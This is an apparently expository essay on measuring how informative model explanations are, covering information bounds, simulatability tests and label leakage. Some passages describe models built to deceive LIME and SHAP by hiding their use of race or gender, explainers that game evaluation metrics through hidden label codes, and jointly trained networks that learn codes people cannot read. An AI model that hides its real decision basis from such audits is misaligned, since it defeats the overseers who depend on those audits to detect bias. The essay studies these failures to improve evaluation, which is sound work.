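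The range of possible information is particularly wide for ten classes and 20 per cent accuracy. An explanation that reveals only whether a handwritten digit is odd leaves five equally likely digits, so the best accuracy is 20 per cent. Because it halves the possibilities, it provides exactly 1 bit. If each explanation instead raises the probability of one digit to 20 per cent and leaves the others equally likely, the accuracy is the same but the information is only 0.06 bits. Hellman and Raviv's limit allows up to 1.72 bits at this accuracy. Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, point out that this limit becomes very loose once the conditional entropy exceeds one bit. Their alternative, H(Y|E) ≥ −log₂(1 − ε*), gives the correct maximum of 1 bit for the digits.

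### Two kinds of 80 per cent

Many experiments have two classes of roughly equal size, so we will work through the 80 per cent row. Suppose wolves and huskies are equally common, and we want to compare two explainers.

One explainer always shows a patch of background, either snow or grass. The class is "wolf" for 80 per cent of snow patches and "husky" for 80 per cent of grass patches, so a classifier that sees only the patch can be at most 80 per cent accurate. Each patch leaves h(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the class, so the mutual information between explanation and class is 0.28 bits.

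The other explainer shows the animal's face in 60 per cent of cases, which identifies the class, and a patch of fog in the remaining 40 per cent, which gives no information about it. An evaluator classifies all the faces and half of the fog patches correctly, so its accuracy is 60 + 20 = 80 per cent. Only the fog patches leave uncertainty, 1 bit each, so the average uncertainty is 0.40 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 bits, more than twice that of the background explainer.

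Accuracy counts a low-confidence correct answer the same as a certain one, so it can't distinguish these explainers. An experimenter can do better by having the evaluator output probabilities and measuring its log-loss, also called cross-entropy. If q(y|e) is the probability the evaluator gives to class y after seeing explanation e, the log-loss is the average of −log₂ q(Y|E). For a single example, the loss is 0 bits if the evaluator gives the correct class a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gives a probability of one half, and large if it is confidently wrong.

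The average log-loss can't be lower than H(Y|E), by a standard result known as Gibbs' inequality, and it reaches that value only when the evaluator's probabilities are exactly right. This gives another lower bound:

I(E;Y) ≥ H(Y) − log-loss.

For the background explainer, an ideal evaluator would always assign probability 0.8 to the more likely class, giving a log-loss of 0.72 and a bound of 0.28 bits. For the explainer that shows faces or fog, it would assign probability 1 when shown a face and 0.5 when shown fog, giving a log-loss of 0.40 and a bound of 0.60 bits. Both bounds equal the true values.

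A poorly calibrated evaluator loses this advantage. If it always gives a probability of 0.99 to the likelier class for the background patches, its accuracy is still 80 per cent, but its log-loss rises to 1.34 and the bound falls to −0.34 bits, which is true but useless. Fano's inequality still gives a bound of 0.28 bits. It makes sense to calibrate the evaluator on data outside the test set, then calculate both bounds and keep the larger. As with accuracy, the result is valid only if it comes from held-out cases.

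### Explanations cannot add to the input

The data-processing inequality limits how informative an explanation can be. Suppose the explainer computes E from the input X and a fixed model, perhaps with some random sampling that is unrelated to the true label. Anyone who already has X then learns nothing more about Y from E, which in symbols is I(E;Y|X) = 0. The information that X and E jointly carry about Y can be split in two ways:

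I(X;Y) + I(E;Y|X) = I(E;Y) + I(X;Y|E).

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(E;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). An attribution map can't contain more information about whether the animal is a wolf than the photograph does.

This holds only if the explanation contains no information about the true label beyond what the input provides. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that wolf and husky are equally likely. If the experimenter asks for an explanation of the true class, the evaluator may be able to tell from the map that the class is "wolf", which the photograph could not show. I(E;Y|X) can then be as large as H(Y|X), all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. The same problem can arise when the experimenter explains the model's training data, because the model may have memorised those labels.

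When the target is Ŷ, the inequality holds but has no practical effect. The input completely determines the model's prediction, so I(X;Ŷ) equals H(Ŷ), which is already the upper limit on the information any explanation can carry about Ŷ.

### Why explanations can still beat the full text

The inequality compares the best possible predictors, so a particular evaluator can still do better on E than on X. This has happened with text. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) presents a text classifier that produces its own explanations. A "local" layer scores each phrase of the input by its contribution to the prediction. A "global" layer retrieves the stored phrases from the training texts that are most similar to the model's representation of the whole input.

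On sentences from film reviews, a FRESH classifier trained on the local phrases was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the full sentences and 93 per cent for one trained on the global phrases. Classifiers trained on explanations from four earlier methods were 59 to 81 per cent accurate. Each explanation from the new model contained at most two phrases. The test set had 1,821 sentences, so the three-point gap between the global phrases and the full sentences is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences.

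Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the input. More specifically, their examples suggest that the phrases convey the explained model's classification in a form that is much easier to classify than the input. For a sentence complaining of "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the global layer retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". For a review that called a film corny and predictable but heart-warming, it retrieved "spell binding fun". The model had already classified this mixed review as positive, and the phrase is plainly positive.

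The design encourages this, because the global layer is trained to predict the label from the phrases it retrieves. In one version of the model, its predictions agreed perfectly with the final output. The explained models were also better classifiers than the evaluator, with accuracies of 94 to 95 per cent on a separate set of sentences, so their decisions were useful to it. The 93 per cent is therefore weak evidence that "tumble weed" influenced the prediction.

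If the two classes are equally common, 93 per cent accuracy implies that the phrases contain at least 0.63 bits of class information. A fixed procedure computed the phrases from the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality the sentence must also contain at least 0.63 bits. This is a stronger bound than the 0.53 bits implied by the evaluator's 90 per cent accuracy on the full text.

### Information that a given predictor can use

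Mutual information has no way to express what the explanation gained in this case, since it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that reader with a chosen set of predictors, the predictive family V. Each predictor g in V outputs a probability distribution over the classes, written g[E] when it receives the explanation and g[∅] when it receives nothing. The two entropies become the lowest average log-losses within the family:

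H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ g[∅](Y)] and H_V(Y|E) = inf E[−log₂ g[E](Y)],

where "inf" is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach, and E[·] is an average over cases. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(E→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E).

If a predictor in the family V can output some distribution, V must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Predictors can then ignore an unhelpful explanation, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

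Their main example is encryption. With unlimited computation, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, because one can be worked out from the other. But it is almost useless to any realistic language classifier, so decrypting it creates usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about the internal representations of neural networks, which may encode a class in such a convoluted way that a later model can't use it.

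A lamp with two switches shows how an explanation can have this effect. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, each switch is up half the time, and the explained model predicts the lamp perfectly. A logistic regression given the two switch positions can do no better than guessing, because neither position is informative alone and no weighted sum separates on from off. With the model's output coded as 1 for on and 0 for off, the Shapley values of both switches are +0.25 when the lamp is on and −0.25 when it is off, so a logistic regression given these values is always right.

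The switch positions and the Shapley values each carry 1 bit of mutual information about the lamp. For logistic regression, the usable information is 0 bits in the positions and 1 bit in the Shapley values. The explainer adds no information to the input, but the explained model has already combined the two positions, and the explanation contains the result. The explanation contains little else, since it assigns both switches the same value in every case.

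The conditional form measures what the explanation adds when the evaluator also has the input:

I_V(E→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X, E).

For logistic regression and the lamp, this is 1 bit. Without a predictive family, the corresponding quantity is I(E;Y|X), which is zero for every explanation that satisfies the conditions of the data-processing inequality, so all of them would count as worthless. REV, a measure for free-text rationales, applies this conditioning by comparing a rationale with a vacuous one that only restates the input and the label.

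### What the choice of family decides

Usable information can change with either the explanation or the family V, much as the AUC varied between Mougan and colleagues' seven evaluators. If the target is Ŷ and V contains the explained model, the input alone already allows perfect prediction, so the conditional usable information is zero for any explanation. To find any benefit, the experimenter has to choose a family that can't do everything the explained model does. A claim that an explanation contains 0.4 usable bits is therefore incomplete without a description of V.

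In return, usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from n explanations, which holds with high probability if the predictors' log-probabilities stay within fixed limits. One term of the bound grows with the complexity of the predictor family, and another depends only on n. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many explanations. A complex family needs more data to avoid overfitting, while a very simple one may miss the relationship between explanation and class. Estimators of ordinary mutual information have no comparable guarantee for complex data, and some have a large bias or variance.

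The log-loss bound from earlier fits into this scheme. If V can express any constant guess, a trained evaluator from V satisfies

H(Y) − log-loss ≤ I_V(E→Y) ≤ I(E;Y).

An experimenter who reports the left-hand side on enough held-out cases has a cautious estimate of both kinds of information.

V-information also has a version for single cases, pointwise V-information, which is the log-probability of the correct class with the explanation minus its log-probability without it. This can be negative, even though the average can't. A negative value means the predictor would have done better on that case by ignoring its input, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

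### Measuring relevance and informativeness in text

Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, tried to estimate two quantities for the same explanations. They call I(X;E) relevance, because it measures the connection to the input, and I(Y;E) predictive informativeness. An explanation that only names the class would be informative but barely relevant.

Their data came from e-SNLI, in which each pair of sentences has a label for how they relate: entailment, contradiction or neutral. They compared words that people had marked as important with free-text explanations from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's prompt included the correct label, so the data-processing limit does not apply to its explanations. Three embedding models, from OpenAI, Cohere and the RoBERTa family, turned the texts into lists of numbers.

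Zhu and Rudzicz estimated informativeness using V-information with a single linear layer as the predictor. They estimated relevance using InfoNCE, which trains a model to pick, from a batch of N explanations, the one that belongs to a given input. The estimate rises as the model gets better at this, but it cannot exceed log N.

The choice of embedding strongly affected the results. For the human-marked words, the estimated relevance was 3.41 nats with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.06 with RoBERTa's (a nat is 1.44 bits). The explanations were identical, so these figures partly measure the embeddings. The larger value is also close to the method's ceiling, since most batches contained 64 pairs and log 64 is 4.16 nats. Several individual explanations scored exactly at that ceiling (4.1589), so their true relevance may be much higher.

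Informativeness was close to zero with both of these embeddings. The highest average was 0.032 nats, for ChatGPT's explanations with RoBERTa, out of a possible 1.10 if the three labels were equally common. With OpenAI's embeddings, the estimate for the same texts was slightly negative. True V-information can't be negative, so this must be estimation error. Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that the values may be small because the numbers within an embedding are highly correlated. The predictor may also have been weak, because they trained the linear layers for at most ten passes through the data, sometimes with learning rates below 0.00001, which may have left the layers close to their starting point.

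The scores for single cases raise a similar doubt. The words "man woman", from a pair of sentences that differed in the person's sex, scored 3.56 nats for "contradiction". A score that high is only possible if the predictor without the explanation gave the correct label a probability below 3 per cent. A sensible predictor with no evidence would give each label about a third, so much of the apparent gain came from a bad baseline.

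Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the estimates with other ratings of the same explanations. Overlap in words and meaning between input and explanation accounted for 57 to 60 per cent of the variation in relevance for ChatGPT's texts with OpenAI's and Cohere's embeddings, so the relevance estimate seems to measure what its name suggests. Informativeness was harder to interpret. A language model's ratings of the reasoning accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of its variation with OpenAI's and RoBERTa's embeddings, and the direction of the relationship was inconsistent, as human-marked words with higher informativeness tended to have lower reasoning ratings.

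They conclude that ChatGPT's explanations trade off relevance against informativeness, while the human-marked words do not. The evidence for this difference is weak, because with OpenAI's embeddings the correlation between the two scores was almost the same for ChatGPT's explanations (−0.056) as for the marked words (−0.059).

One of their examples shows why measuring both quantities is useful. The sentences were about a man bowling at an alley and a man who is a professional bowler, with the correct label "neutral". ChatGPT's explanation was that "it does not indicate any opinion about the man or the activity". Its relevance was 0.0075 nats, close to the minimum, but its informativeness was 1.70. The explanation would suit almost any neutral pair, and its phrasing is enough to identify the label.

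## Tests of whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Explanations are supposed to help people understand a model, and someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Some researchers therefore test explanations by asking readers to predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined the basic task, *forward simulation*, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

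They proposed it for studies with simplified tasks, which are easier to run than studies of a real application, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a related task, *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), made this task easier to run on a large scale by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's new output.

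The reader sees the input, which the evaluator in the explanation-only test does not, so the experimenter has to compare the reader's scores with and without the explanation.

Four later designs change these conditions. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) sends a simple classifier a few words from the text. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) provides explanations while a second model learns to imitate the first, then withholds them in the test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) does the same with people in place of the second model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called AXE, which checks whether cases that are similar in the highlighted features also have similar outputs.

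| Test | Target | What the reader sees in the test | When the explanation is available | Baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-only accuracy | Y or Ŷ | Explanation | Training and test | Best constant guess |
| Forward simulation | Ŷ | Input and explanation | Test | None in the original definition |
| Treviso and Martins | Ŷ | Explanation, plus part of the input in one task | Training and test | None, but random words serve as a comparison |
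| Pruthi and colleagues | Ŷ | Input | Training only | Accuracy after training without explanations |
| Colin and colleagues | Ŷ | Input | Training only | Accuracy after training without explanations (as a ratio) |
| AXE | Ŷ | Values of the top-ranked features | Test | None |

### Sending a few words to a simple reader

Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as a message. The explainer picks a few words from a text, and a linear classifier, which they call the layperson, has to recover the explained model's prediction from those words without their order. They wanted a simple classifier because a powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. The communication success rate is the share of test cases in which the layperson's answer matches the model's. For ordinary text classification, this is the same as explanation-only accuracy against Ŷ.

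On film reviews, with messages of ten words, the success rate was 93.1 per cent when the explainer chose the words with the highest attention weights (the weights the model uses to combine the words). It was 86.3 per cent for a gradient method and 67.3 per cent for random words, a comparison the main FRESH experiments lacked. The choice of words therefore accounts for up to 26 points, though some of this may come from the explainer's knowledge of the prediction, as with FRESH.

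A second task shows why the baseline matters. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The layperson saw the whole second sentence and four words from the first. It matched the model in 78.7 per cent of cases with attention-based words and 75.8 per cent with random words. With the second sentence alone it matched the model in about 74 per cent, so the explanation added less than five points.

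Treviso and Martins also showed the selected words to people, in shuffled order. With five words per film review, people's answers matched the model's in 89.3 per cent of cases for attention and 73.5 per cent for gradients, so attention ranked above gradients, as it had with the machine. But their task was to label the review, not to predict the model's answer. Their answers would match the model's whenever the words conveyed the sentiment and the model had classified the review correctly, so the result is little evidence of whether they understood the model.

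In a further experiment, they trained the explainer and the machine layperson together. On the sentence pairs, the machine layperson then reached 93.5 per cent but people reached only 58.0, which suggests that the two networks had learned a code that people couldn't read.

### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues compare explanations to the comments of a university admissions committee. An applicant can study earlier applications and their outcomes to work out what the committee wants. If the committee also explains those decisions, the applicant should get better at predicting future ones, for which no explanation exists yet.

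In their test, the explained model is the "teacher" and a second model is the "student". The student trains on inputs and the teacher's predictions, with or without explanations, and in the test it receives only inputs. If A is the share of unseen cases in which student and teacher agree, the value of the explanations is

A(trained with explanations) − A(trained without explanations).

Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways for the student to use the explanations. *Attention regularisation* penalises the student when its attention weights differ from the pattern of words the explainer marked. *Multitask learning* requires the student to reproduce the marks as well as the prediction.

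In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Each explainer marked a tenth of the words. One of the controls was a label code, which marked the first tenth of the words if the prediction was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. The table gives the percentage agreement between teacher and student for some of the explainers. LIME estimates the importance of words by fitting a linear model to altered versions of the text. A BiLSTM is an older type of neural network.

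| Explanations in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews, attention regularisation | BERT student, 2,000 reviews, attention regularisation | BiLSTM student, 4,000 reviews, multitask learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 |

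For the BERT student, attention-based explanations added between two and three points, while LIME added nothing. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that attention works best and that the test can't be gamed with the label code. The BiLSTM results support this less clearly. Random words added 4.7 points and the label code 6.3, so the extra training task seems to help this student almost regardless of what the marks contain. Random words are therefore the better baseline, and against them the gain from attention falls from 7.0 points to 2.3. With 8,000 reviews, the label code reached 85.7 per cent, random words 86.4 and attention 88.3.

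Agreement with an accurate teacher is also ambiguous, because the marked words may only make the student better at recognising sentiment. A perfect judge of sentiment that knew nothing about this teacher would agree with it 93.5 per cent of the time. The student that reached 95.2 per cent must therefore have reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes, but one that reached 92.6 per cent may not have.

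*Learning to Scaffold* (2022), which builds on this design to optimise explanations for teaching, describes the key assumption that a student with good explanations should learn to simulate the teacher better than a student with bad ones or none. The assumption fails if the student can't use a good explanation. Marks from DeepLIFT raised the BERT student's agreement by 0.5 points with attention regularisation and 1,000 reviews, but lowered it by 1.6 points with multitask learning and 4,000 reviews.

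Pruthi and colleagues measured how much the choice of student and training method changes the ranking of explainers. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.52 across combinations of the two. It was 0.95 when they changed only settings such as the learning rate. They recommend averaging over several kinds of student.

### The same design with people

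Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on 30 crowdworkers, divided into three groups. Each person studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the model's output on 20 reviews without them. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so judging the sentiment correctly would not be enough to predict its output. The average accuracy was 68 per cent with LIME, 69 per cent with attention and 75 per cent with random words, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

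With ten people per group, the study is too small to show that explanations don't help, but it leaves the machine results without supporting evidence from people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the two sets of results differ and that the machine test never tried to reproduce what a human participant sees.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant saw five images with the explained model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images, and repeated this twice with further images. Some participants also saw attribution maps during training, but nobody saw them in the test. If the participants' accuracy is P(K) after K training images with explanations and P₀(K) after the same images without, then

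Utility-K = P(K) / P₀(K),

and a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. Because this is a ratio, a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts for more than a rise from 80 to 90.

One of the three tasks repeated the experiment with wolves, huskies and snow. The model had misclassified half of the images, so participants who only recognised the animals would do badly. After the third session, participants' accuracy was 62.9 per cent without explanations and 84.1 per cent with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions using a network's internal activations and gradients. Over all sessions, Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34, compared with 0.95 for the maps given to a control group. Those maps showed visually striking regions and came from an algorithm that did not use the model. This makes it unlikely that Grad-CAM helped merely by keeping people interested.

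The benefit depended on the task. The best methods had a utility of 1.13 for telling two families of leaves apart. For two species of fox that the model often confused, none of the six methods gave a significant benefit, and their utilities ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image matter, but not which features of those parts. If the model uses the ears of both foxes, a map that marks the ears doesn't show whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour. Across the tasks, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

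### Looking up cases with similar features

AXE applies to tables of data, where each case has named features such as age or income, and an explanation gives each feature an importance. It works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation of a case ranks highest.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to it on those features, ignoring all others.
3. Predict the explained model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
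4. Repeat this for every case, with a new choice of features each time, and report the share of correct predictions.

The case should not count as its own neighbour, because with k = 1 the prediction would otherwise always be right. The published pseudocode doesn't include this exclusion.

Suppose the model approves a loan whenever income is above a threshold and ignores height. If an explanation ranks income first, the neighbours will have similar incomes and usually the same outcome. If it ranks height first, the neighbours will be a mixture of approvals and refusals. AXE uses only real cases, unlike tests that change one feature and measure the change in output. Those tests can create unrealistic cases, on which a model may behave oddly.

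Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built to mislead the explanation methods LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or gender, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that these methods generate, so that they would report a harmless feature as the most important. Rawal and colleagues constructed truthful explanations that named the protected attribute and false ones that named the harmless feature. AXE scored the truthful explanations higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the false ones (0.680 to 0.765) for all ten models. Of two measures based on changing the inputs, one failed to rank the truthful explanation above the false one for three models, and the other failed for seven.

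This case is easy for AXE because a single feature determined the output and so predicts it almost perfectly. If a harmless feature had nearly duplicated the protected attribute, both explanations would have scored about the same.

### Exchanging explanations within a class

If someone randomly shuffles the attribution maps among all photographs with the target class "wolf", then does the same for "husky", almost every photograph gets a map made for a different photograph. A map might mark the left edge, where the original photograph had snow, although the new one has snow only on the right.

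Explanation-only accuracy can't detect this. The shuffle leaves the set of maps within each class unchanged, and so P(E|Y). It doesn't change P(Y) either, so the joint distribution

P(E, Y) = P(Y) P(E|Y)

stays the same. Every quantity that depends only on this distribution also stays the same, including the accuracy of any evaluator, the mutual information and the usable information. If the experimenter shuffles the training and test sets separately, the evaluator even receives exactly the same pairs of map and class as before. The argument works for Ŷ too, as long as the shuffle stays within groups that share a prediction.

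Measuring the mutual information between explanation and input, I(X;E), which Zhu and Rudzicz call relevance, can reveal the exchange. Before the random shuffle, I(X;E) may be many bits. Afterwards, a photograph and its map are connected only through the class, so by the data-processing inequality I(X;E) can't exceed I(E;Y), the mutual information between explanation and class. That is at most 1 bit for two equally common classes.

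A prediction test can detect that explanations have been exchanged between inputs only if it connects each explanation with its own input. Treviso and Martins's test on film reviews can't detect this, because the layperson sees only the message. Their test on sentence pairs might, since words from another pair may not fit the second sentence. In forward simulation, a reader sees both the input and the explanation and could notice a mismatch, but will not if they rely on the explanation alone.

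The student in Pruthi and colleagues' design receives a text with some words marked. If the marks come from another review, they will fall on more or less arbitrary words, and I expect them to help about as much as marks on random words. If the maps in Colin and colleagues' study came from other images, participants would see irrelevant parts of the image highlighted, which should make the model's rule harder to work out. AXE would look up neighbours using features that matter for a different case.

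These tests can still miss an exchange of explanations within a class if the explanations are all alike. For example, if the snow is always in the bottom strip, the maps for different wolf images are interchangeable. In the AXE experiment with deceptive models, all truthful explanations named the same feature, so exchanging them would have changed nothing. Missing such an exchange is not a defect, because each explanation would still be true of its new case. Shuffling explanations within a class is also a useful control, because the drop in readers' scores measures how much they used information specific to each case.

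### An explanation that only names the class

An explainer that prints only the predicted class gets a perfect score in forward simulation, just as it does in the explanation-only test against Ŷ. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this. If readers are right 80 per cent of the time from the input alone, printing the class raises their accuracy by 20 points, the most any explanation could add. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, a version of the test for text explanations, is meant to correct for this by scoring cases separately according to whether the explanation reveals the answer.

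Treviso and Martins's explainer has to use words from the text, but it can use them as a code. Pruthi and colleagues point out that it could send a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. They also claim that their own label code, which marks the first or second tenth of the words, would get a perfect score in this test. That would be true if the layperson saw the positions of the words, but it doesn't, so the code would mostly be lost.

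Treviso and Martins tried to prevent such codes when they trained the explainer and layperson together by banning very common words and hiding the model's prediction from the explainer most of the time. These precautions don't apply to explainers that someone else has built.

Withholding explanations in the test removes the advantage entirely. The student already receives the teacher's predictions during training, so a label that repeats them adds nothing. Colin and colleagues give this as a reason for their design. The label code scored 82.8 per cent, almost nine points below training without explanations, partly because of the training method. Attention regularisation pushed the student to concentrate on the beginning of each review, which is a poor place to learn about sentiment.

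AXE accepts only a ranking of features, so the explainer can't state the class directly. It could rank one feature first for every approval and another for every refusal, but this wouldn't help either, because AXE predicts from the neighbours' outputs alone and doesn't treat the choice of feature as a code for the class.

An explainer that knows the model's outputs can still get a high AXE score by searching for a feature that happens to work. Suppose ten features are independent of each other and unrelated to the output, approvals and refusals are equally common, and AXE uses one feature and one neighbour. The nearest neighbour on any one feature then has the right output about half the time. The explainer can try the features in turn and give the top rank to one whose neighbour has the right output. It fails only when all ten neighbours are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.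 The AXE score would be 99.9 per cent, although every explanation names a feature that the model ignores. Using more neighbours would not solve this, but requiring the explainer to name the same features for similar cases might.

### What an explanation adds to a known prediction

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) assume that the reader already knows the model's prediction f(x₀) for a case x₀. The reader also knows that the model f belongs to some set of functions, such as all decision trees with three levels. The prediction rules out every function in the set that gives a different value at x₀. An explanation may also rule out functions that would have received a different explanation. If it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction rules out, it is *trivial*. An explanation that only repeats f(x₀) is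 therefore trivial, even though it is perfectly accurate.

Ruling out a few functions isn't worth much if thousands of similar ones remain. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation *informative* only if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the set, which for a set of functions F is

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For infinite sets, the maximum becomes a least upper bound. The complexity is high if the set nearly always contains a function that fits the random signs. Someone who knows only that the model belongs to such a set can predict little about its behaviour on new inputs.

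The gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, is informative if the model is linear. Suppose f(x) = wx + b, and the reader knows that f(1) = 3. Many lines pass through this point, but only f(x) = 2x + 1 also has a slope of 2. If the explanation gives this slope, the reader can predict the model's output for every x.

The result is different if the model could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1. If such a function fits the random signs and gives the right prediction at x₀, we can bend it in a tiny region around x₀ until its slope at x₀ matches the explanation, without changing its values at the other inputs. It fits the signs as well as before, so the complexity doesn't fall. The gradient rules out some functions, but the reader learns nothing from it about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

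Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for trees with few levels. Yet a simple evaluator may recover the prediction perfectly by adding up the SHAP values. An evaluator can therefore score perfectly in the explanation-only test while learning nothing, in this sense, beyond the prediction itself.

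They conclude that current methods provide no tangible information about complex models unless the developer also guarantees something, for example that the model is simple or that the explanation holds in a whole region around the case. I think this is too strong a claim about practice. The proofs treat a function with a sharp kink at x₀ as at least as plausible as a smooth one, and they consider one explanation at a time. Pruthi and colleagues' students received a thousand or more explanations, and the BERT students started with a good deal of knowledge about language. The students' gains don't contradict the theorems, but they show that explanations can help a reader with reasonable expectations even without a guarantee.

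### Whether usefulness is the right standard

The case for judging explanations by whether they help people predict a model is that people want them for this purpose. Someone deciding when to rely on a model needs to anticipate its errors, and an explanation that merely sounds convincing won't help. Colin and colleagues cite psychological research in which the function of explanations is to support learning and generalisation. The standard also applies to any type of explanation and doesn't require knowing the correct one. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) counts forward simulation among the tests that can provide evidence of both faithfulness and intelligibility, since the explanation has to fit the model and the reader has to understand it.

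The same reasoning applies to tools for studying a model's internals. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on these features with ordinary classifiers trained on the activations, under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The feature-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

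The features can only make the class information in the activations easier to use, and the experiment is good evidence that current features don't do this reliably. It is weaker evidence about whether the features describe the language model's concepts correctly, because an accurate description doesn't have to produce a better classifier.

The main argument against the standard is that a useful summary need not be faithful. Suppose the explained model responds to pale skies, and in all available photographs a pale sky goes with snow on the ground. The explanation "the model looks for snow" would let people predict the model's output for every one of these photographs. But the explanation is false, and people who rely on it will be wrong about a photograph of snow under a dark sky. AXE would have the same difficulty with a table that had one column for snow and one for sky.

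Faithful explanations can also be useless to a reader. A complete list of the model's weights determines every output, but nobody could use it to make predictions by hand. Colin and colleagues compared their results with deletion, a measure of faithfulness that removes the highlighted pixels and records how far the model's score falls. Methods that did well on deletion were no more useful to people, and some of the best on deletion were among the least useful. This is only weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, because it covers six methods on three tasks and deletion is itself a flawed measure. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, the rankings by student accuracy agreed moderately with two measures of faithfulness (average rank correlation 0.39).

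Testing readers on altered inputs can reveal some of the false but useful explanations. Someone who believes the story about snow will give the wrong answer when the experimenter darkens the sky. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) combines this idea with the student design for models that answer questions about a text. One student learned from the model's answers alone and another from its answers and explanations, and both then predicted its answers to altered texts. The study compared the gains from explanations with those in a second evaluation, which used a judge instead of a trained student. For attributions that a template had turned into sentences, the two sets of gains were weakly or even negatively correlated. An explanation that helps one reader predict a model may not help another, so anyone who claims that an explanation is useful has to specify which reader it helps.

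## Label leakage: class information added by the explainer

An explainer can reveal the class without naming it. For example, it can keep only a full stop from a film review if the model classifies the review as positive, and only a comma if the model classifies it as negative. Almost every review contains both marks, so the explainer can nearly always do this. An evaluator trained on these explanations soon learns the rule and then recovers Ŷ every time.

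Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, use this example to show how an explanation can encode a prediction without offering any evidence for it. A reader who saw a full stop in a review would learn nothing about the verdict without knowing that the explainer had picked it, because all the information is in the explainer's choice.

Such a choice can carry a lot of information even when the explanation is tiny. Picking one pixel from a 784-pixel image can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.32 bits.

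### Training the explainer and the evaluator together

Nobody has to design such a code, because ordinary training can produce one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a pair of neural networks together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor guesses the class from those features. The selector is thus the explainer and the predictor is the evaluator. Training maximises the average of

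log q(Y | selected features) − λR(s),

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the true class, R(s) increases with the number of features in the selection s, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. L2X has a fixed limit on the number of features instead of the penalty.

The selector receives the whole input, so it can infer the class itself, and the objective doesn't require the selected features to be evidence for that class. Suppose that early in training, the selector happens to pick a pixel in the top left corner slightly more often for images of a 3. The predictor can then improve by raising the probability of "3" whenever it receives that pixel. Picking the pixel for images of a 3 now improves the objective, so the selector does it more often, and the two networks gradually develop a code in which that pixel stands for "3".

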